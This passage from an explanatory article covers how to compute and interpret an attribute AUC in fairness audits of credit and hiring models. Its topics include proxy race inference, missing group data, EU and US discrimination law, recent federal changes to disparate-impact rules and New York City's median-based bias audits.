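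Across areas, though, the errors often do depend on the outcome, because location affects both the inferred race and the loan or price a person gets. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an extreme example. A rich neighbourhood has 70 residents from the comparison group and 30 from the protected group, and a poor one has the reverse. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The true approval gap is 0.40, which corresponds to an attribute AUC of 0.70. An auditor who infers each person's group from the neighbourhood finds a gap of 1 and an AUC of 1. This method misclassifies 30% of the people in each recorded group. If errors at that rate had been random, they would have reduced the AUC to 0.58.

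In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) found both effects in real data. They linked the self-reported race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters to average car insurance premiums for people of the same age, sex and postcode, then inferred race from names and addresses. The inference was right for 81% of voters, but it classified almost a third of Black voters as white.

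| How race enters the comparison | Extra monthly premium, Black over white |
|---|---|
| Self-reported race | $2.66 |
| Inferred race, with everyone given their true group's average premium | $1.71 |
| Inferred race, with the actual premiums | $3.42 |

The second row shows the effect of mixing groups alone, which shrinks the gap about as much as the formula predicts. The third row adds the link between errors and prices, which more than reverses the shrinkage. Errors were more common in postcodes whose racial make-up was unusual for the state, and they remained correlated with premiums after adjustment for local income, poverty and unemployment. Errors and outcomes are probably less strongly related in other settings, because premiums in this data set vary only by postcode, age and sex. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) also warns that a poor proxy for the protected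 attribute can make bias look smaller or larger.

### Using the probabilities

An analyst can count each person partly in both groups, in proportion to their probability of belonging to each, instead of assigning them to one. For an attribute AUC, each pair gets a weight equal to the probability that one person belongs to the comparison group times the probability that the other belongs to the protected group. Chen and colleagues proved that this weighting gives the correct approval gap in large samples if outcomes are unrelated to race among people with the same name and address. This condition fails if a lender treats neighbours differently because of their race.

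In *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025) assume the opposite, that among people of the same race, approval is unrelated to name and address. They fit a linear regression of approval on the race probabilities, then use it to estimate each group's approval rate by setting the probability of belonging to that group to 1.

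The next table shows these methods applied to Chen and colleagues' two neighbourhoods. The first two policies are theirs. In the second, the lender approves 70% and 80% of the two groups in the rich neighbourhood, and 20% and 30% in the poor one. In the third, the lender approves 60% of the comparison group and 20% of the protected group in both neighbourhoods.

| What decides approval | True gap | Likeliest group | Weighting | Regression |
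|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood only | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 2.50 |
| Neighbourhood, with some preference for the protected group | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 1.15 |
| Group only | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.40 |

Each of the two probability methods is exact under its own assumption but badly wrong under the other's. The regression's estimate is obviously wrong here because a gap cannot exceed 1, but a milder violation of its assumption would produce a wrong estimate that looks plausible.

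Real lending probably lies between these cases. Fisher and colleagues reduce the problem by inferring race from surnames alone, which removes the direct effect of location but makes the estimates less precise. In a partly simulated test on 2023 mortgage data from Los Angeles, their approach cut the typical error in the impact ratio between Black and white applicants from 10.6 percentage points to 2.2. They also adjusted the race probabilities for income, which may explain part of the gain. They work at Stratyfy, a company in the lending field, so an independent replication would be useful.

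*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) introduced BIRDiE, a method with a weaker assumption. According to Chasalow and colleagues, it assumes only that outcomes are unrelated to names among people of the same race in the same area. BIRDiE clearly outperformed earlier methods on North Carolina voters whose race was known. Chasalow and colleagues extended this kind of inference to countries and ethnic groups that lack census tables of names, using lists of typical names that a language model can generate. They tested their approach on Lebanese voters' religious sects, among other data.

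These methods estimate rates and averages, so to get the AUC of a score, the analyst can estimate both groups' approval rates at many thresholds and measure the area under the resulting ROC curve. The report should state which assumption the method makes and, if possible, check the result on a sample of people who have reported their own group. Xin and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold such data so that the insurer never sees it.

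### Missing records and people without a score

An auditor who drops applicants with no recorded group assumes that they resemble everyone else. The auditor can find out how much this assumption could affect the AUC by trying the extreme cases. Suppose the records show 400 people in each group, both with 60% approved, and another 200 applicants with no recorded group, half of them approved. The AUC among the recorded applicants is 0.5. If all the approved applicants without a recorded group belong to the comparison group and all the refused ones to the protected group, the approval rates are 68% and 48% and the AUC is 0.60. The reverse gives 0.40. These limits are wide because the auditor has assumed nothing about the missing groups. To report a narrower range, the auditor needs a reason to believe that the unrecorded applicants are not so different from the rest.

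Other people have a known group but no score. For example, a lender may reject applicants for having no credit history before the model scores them. *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) restricts pairwise statistical parity to cases where the whole population is ranked, because the make-up of a selected subset can be very different from the population's.

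Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and an automatic check rejects 100 of the men and 400 of the women. If the model's scores have the same distribution among the remaining men and women, the AUC is 0.5. But if the auditor includes the rejected applicants and ties them all for last place, the AUC is 0.65.

People who never applied are harder to include, because many of them did not want a loan. Ranking them all at the bottom would count a lack of interest as a refusal. But if women stayed away because the lender advertised only to men, or because they expected a refusal, an audit of applicants alone will not show this. The auditor can compare each group's share of applicants with its share of the people who could reasonably have applied, and report any shortfall separately from the AUC.

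## What the number can show in a discrimination case

An attribute AUC can help show that a practice puts one group at a disadvantage. Under European and American law, a discrimination case also depends on what caused the disadvantage and whether it is justified, and the AUC alone cannot establish either.

### The three elements in EU law

The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 defines indirect discrimination in much the same way as the EU's other equality directives. The claimant must identify an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice that puts people from a protected group at a particular disadvantage compared with others. The measure is still lawful if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

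The AUC does little to help a claimant prove the first element. The claimant has to identify a specific practice, such as the scoring model, the threshold or the use of postcodes, and a high AUC could come from any of them. The AUC also can't show whether the practice is neutral. A model that uses sex as an input may have the same AUC as one that uses a proxy for sex, but the first would normally be direct discrimination, which is much harder to justify.

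The second element is where the AUC is useful, because it measures how far one group's outcomes fall behind another's.

For the third element, a court needs to know what the lender wants to achieve and whether it could do so with less harm. Žliobaitė expresses this as a constraint that predictions may differ between groups only as much as other characteristics justify. The formula does not set that limit, and Žliobaitė calls finding and justifying it very challenging. An accuracy AUC is more relevant here than an attribute AUC, since a score that barely predicts repayment is a poor way to avoid bad loans.

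Auditors should also check that the law covers the case. EU directives forbid race and sex discrimination in services such as lending, but they forbid age discrimination only in employment. National laws often go further.

### How European courts use statistics

The Court of Justice of the EU has no fixed threshold like the American impact ratio of 0.8. Its best-known statistical case, *Seymour-Smith*, concerned a British rule that only employees with two years' service could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition. These rates give an attribute AUC of 0.54 and an impact ratio of 0.89, and women were 1.4 times as likely as men to fail the condition.

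In 1999 the Court said these figures did not appear to show a considerably smaller percentage of women meeting the condition, which was the test at the time. It added that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted over a long period. The case then returned to the House of Lords, where a majority found the gap large enough but held that the government had justified the rule. An AUC of 0.54 was therefore borderline on the second element, and the Lords decided the case on the third.

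The Court also told national judges to check whether statistics cover enough people and whether they reflect a chance or short-term effect. A confidence interval addresses the first point, and separate AUCs for several years address the second.

Later directives replaced the comparison of percentages with the phrase "particular disadvantage". In *CHEZ* (2015), which concerned an electricity company that put its meters out of reach in a mainly Roma district, the Court held that the disadvantage need not be especially serious. Claimants don't always need statistics. In *O'Flynn* (1996), which concerned migrant workers, the Court accepted that a rule can be indirectly discriminatory if by its nature it is liable to affect one group more.

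Statistics can still be decisive because the burden of proof can shift. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant has to prove that there was none. An AUC well above 0.5 could help shift that burden, particularly when the model is too opaque for the claimant to explain how the disadvantage arises.

### Disparate impact in American law

The American counterpart of indirect discrimination is disparate impact. It began with *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, when the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination.

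The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), describes the three steps of a disparate-impact case. The plaintiff must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

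In the first step, an attribute AUC can show the disparity but not its cause. In 1989, the Supreme Court rejected a case that relied on the high share of non-white workers in an Alaskan cannery's lower-status jobs, because those figures did not show which practice caused the disparity. An AUC for the salaries of a company's whole workforce has the same weakness. An AUC for the scores of everyone who took one test is much closer to what the law requires.

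*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) shows why the choice of outcome matters. Candidates for promotion in a state agency first had to pass a written exam.

| Outcome | White candidates | Black candidates | Impact ratio | Attribute AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 206 of 259 (79.5%) | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Promoted | 35 of 259 (13.5%) | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 1.70 | 0.45 |

The state argued that the final promotions favoured Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was not a defence against a claim by people the exam had excluded. An auditor who had tested only the final decisions would have missed the disparity at issue.

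For the third step, a plaintiff can use both kinds of AUC. Suppose an employer's model has an accuracy AUC of 0.78 and an attribute AUC of 0.62, and removing one input lowers the attribute AUC to 0.55 without changing the accuracy AUC. The version without that input looks like an equally effective alternative with less impact. The plaintiff would still need to compare the two versions at the employer's actual threshold, because models with the same accuracy AUC can differ in how well they choose the top few applicants.

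### The four-fifths rule and statistical significance

The 0.8 limit on the impact ratio comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest rate for any group. They call this a rule of thumb, and failing it doesn't by itself make an employer liable. Feldman and colleagues note that the Supreme Court has resisted a "rigid mathematical formula".

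The guidelines also allow exceptions. A smaller difference can count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers and isn't statistically significant.

Courts often rely on significance tests too. In 1977 the Supreme Court suggested that a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" from the expected number would make chance a doubtful explanation. Two standard deviations correspond roughly to the usual 5% level. The two tests can disagree, as in these invented examples:

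| People per group | Selected, comparison group | Selected, protected group | Impact ratio | Standard deviations | Attribute AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 35% | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.575 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 48% | 0.96 | 2.8 | 0.510 |

The first employer fails the four-fifths rule, but the difference in its selection rates could easily be due to chance. The second passes the rule even though its difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The attribute AUC does not settle either case, so an expert witness should also report the selection rates and the significance test.

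None of the American or European rules described here uses the attribute AUC, and no court ruling, regulator's guidance or technical standard appears to use it either. An expert who presents an attribute AUC will therefore have to explain it from the beginning and translate it into selection rates.

### The federal retreat since 2025

The American government no longer supports disparate-impact liability, the doctrine that these tests serve. President Trump's executive order of April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), made it federal policy to eliminate this liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". He told agencies to give its enforcement low priority and told the Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides state laws that impose it.

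Agencies then began to remove disparate impact from their rules. The Justice Department did so in December 2025, in its regulations for programmes that receive federal money. It did not take public comments, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

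The main change for lenders came in April 2026, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test" from its credit regulations and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule took effect on July 21. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026).

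The Office of Legal Counsel concluded on June 9, 2026, that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. It argues that liability for unequal results alone pressures employers to make decisions based on race. It would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination.

Under this reading, each step becomes harder for the plaintiff. The plaintiff must rule out outside causes and other practices, so an unexplained AUC of 0.60 would not be enough. Selection procedures such as aptitude tests are presumed to be job-related, and the employer needs only a rational business purpose. An alternative must be equally effective after accounting for cost, and the plaintiff loses if its effectiveness is reasonably debatable. In the earlier example of two models with an accuracy AUC of 0.78, the employer could defeat the claim by showing that the second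 model costs more to run.

The guidelines were still in effect when the opinion appeared. According to the National Law Review, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, planned to rescind its part of them, with a final rule projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Other agencies could still apply the guidelines, so an auditor who cites them should first check which agencies do.

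### What remains enforceable

Agencies can change their own rules and priorities, but only Congress can repeal Title VII, which still contains the three steps. An Office of Legal Counsel opinion guides the executive branch but does not bind courts. HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) therefore advises employers that they can still be liable under Title VII and under state and local laws. Employees can still bring private suits, although courts may come to accept some of the government's arguments.

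The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. HUD (2026), the federal housing department, has proposed removing its regulations on them. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* predicts that the protections would survive but become harder to enforce. LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out that the Act also covers mortgages, so the change in the CFPB's rules matters most for credit cards, personal loans and car finance. An audit of a mortgage model may therefore have a legal use that the same audit of a credit card model has lost under the CFPB's rules.

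State law is the other main source of liability. Since January 2026, for example, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups. In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general issued guidance promising to keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, housing and employment, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026), a campaign group that welcomed the guidance.

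Statistics can also support a claim of intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts them as one piece of evidence from which a court may infer intent. The law firm Ogletree Deakins similarly describes measuring differences between groups as a statistical method, not a separate legal theory. An attribute AUC of 0.65 could strengthen other evidence of intent, such as emails or unexplained changes to a threshold, but it does not prove intent by itself.

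### The legal risk of aiming for 0.5

Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden American employers to change test scores or use different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer who finds a high AUC therefore can't lawfully add five points to every woman's score, even if doing so would make the AUC exactly 0.5.

Discarding a test can also be unlawful. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out a fire department promotion exam because white candidates had done better on it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city because it lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

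It is less clear whether an employer may train a new model under a constraint on the attribute AUC and then apply it to everyone in the same way. Žliobaitė sees no problem with using the protected attribute during training if the finished model does not use it. The Office of Legal Counsel is much stricter about race, arguing that even a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. On that view, a constraint that holds the AUC for race at 0.5 would be hard to defend.

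A safer approach is to look for inputs that raise the attribute AUC without helping to predict performance, and to remove them because they are unrelated to the job. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the legal question about any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. That is a good reason to remove an input that doesn't help predict performance, whatever its effect on the AUC.

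### New York City's median test

New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring and promotion tools since 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results, but the city does not set a score the tool must reach.

If a tool makes yes/no selections, the auditor compares selection rates. If it gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates the share of each group that scores above it. The auditor then divides each group's share by the highest share to get the group's impact ratio. The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women.

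This turns any score into a yes/no outcome at a single threshold, which is rarely the one that the employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and the tool distributes them as follows:

| Position in the ranking | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 16 | 4 |
| Next 40% | 34 | 46 |
| Next 40% | 34 | 46 |
| Bottom 10% | 16 | 4 |

Half of the men and half of the women score above the median, so the published impact ratio is 1.00. If men and women are equally likely to outscore each other within each half, the attribute AUC is 0.5. But an employer that interviews only the top 10% will interview 16% of the men and 4% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.25.

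The AUC uses more of the ranking than the median test does. If the women in the bottom half were distributed like the men there, with 34 in the upper band and 16 in the lower, the AUC would rise to 0.53 while the median test would still give 1.00. But few readers would take 0.53 as a sign of a fourfold difference in interviews.

The median test can also understate a more ordinary gap. In the earlier example of two normal distributions 0.2 standard deviations apart, the impact ratio was 0.69 when the lender approved 10% of the higher-scoring group. If the groups are equally large, about 54% of one and 46% of the other score above the median, so the median test gives an impact ratio of 0.85, which would pass the four-fifths rule. Employers should therefore add the selection rates at their own threshold to the figures the city requires.

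### What to report beside the number

A reader needs to know how the auditor calculated an attribute AUC to use it in any of these legal settings. The table shows what to report, with example entries for an invented audit of a mortgage lender.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome | The model's credit score, before manual review, for all complete applications in 2025 |
| Groups | 2,000 men (comparison group) and 2,000 women (protected group) |
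| Direction | Higher scores are better; an AUC above 0.5 means that women are worse off |
| Attribute AUC | 0.556 |
| Ties | Counted as half; 1% of pairs |
| 95% interval | 0.538 to 0.574 |
| Thresholds in use | At 720, the lender approves 10.0% of men and 6.9% of women; the impact ratio is 0.69 |
| Strata | Three income bands, with AUCs of 0.53, 0.54 and 0.52, each plus or minus 0.03 |
| Source of group data | Applicants' own answers; 150 people who gave none are excluded |

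The outcome should match the practice in dispute. This audit tests the model alone, so it can't support a claim about loan officers who overrule it.

The approval rates will usually matter more to a court than the AUC, because they show how many people the practice affected. Here, 138 women got a loan, compared with 200 men. The report should give these counts as well as the percentages, so that the other side can run its own significance test. If the lender changed its threshold during the year, the report should give separate rates for each period.

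The report should explain why the auditor chose income as a stratum, and include the results without it. A claimant may argue that the lender's measure of income is unfair, for example because it ignores part-time earnings. A defendant may want to add more factors. Publishing both results lets a court see how much of the case depends on the choice to stratify by income.

If the auditor inferred people's groups instead of asking them, the auditor should report the method, its error rate, and how the errors might be related to the outcome. A figure based on guesses from surnames and addresses is easier to challenge than one based on applicants' own answers.
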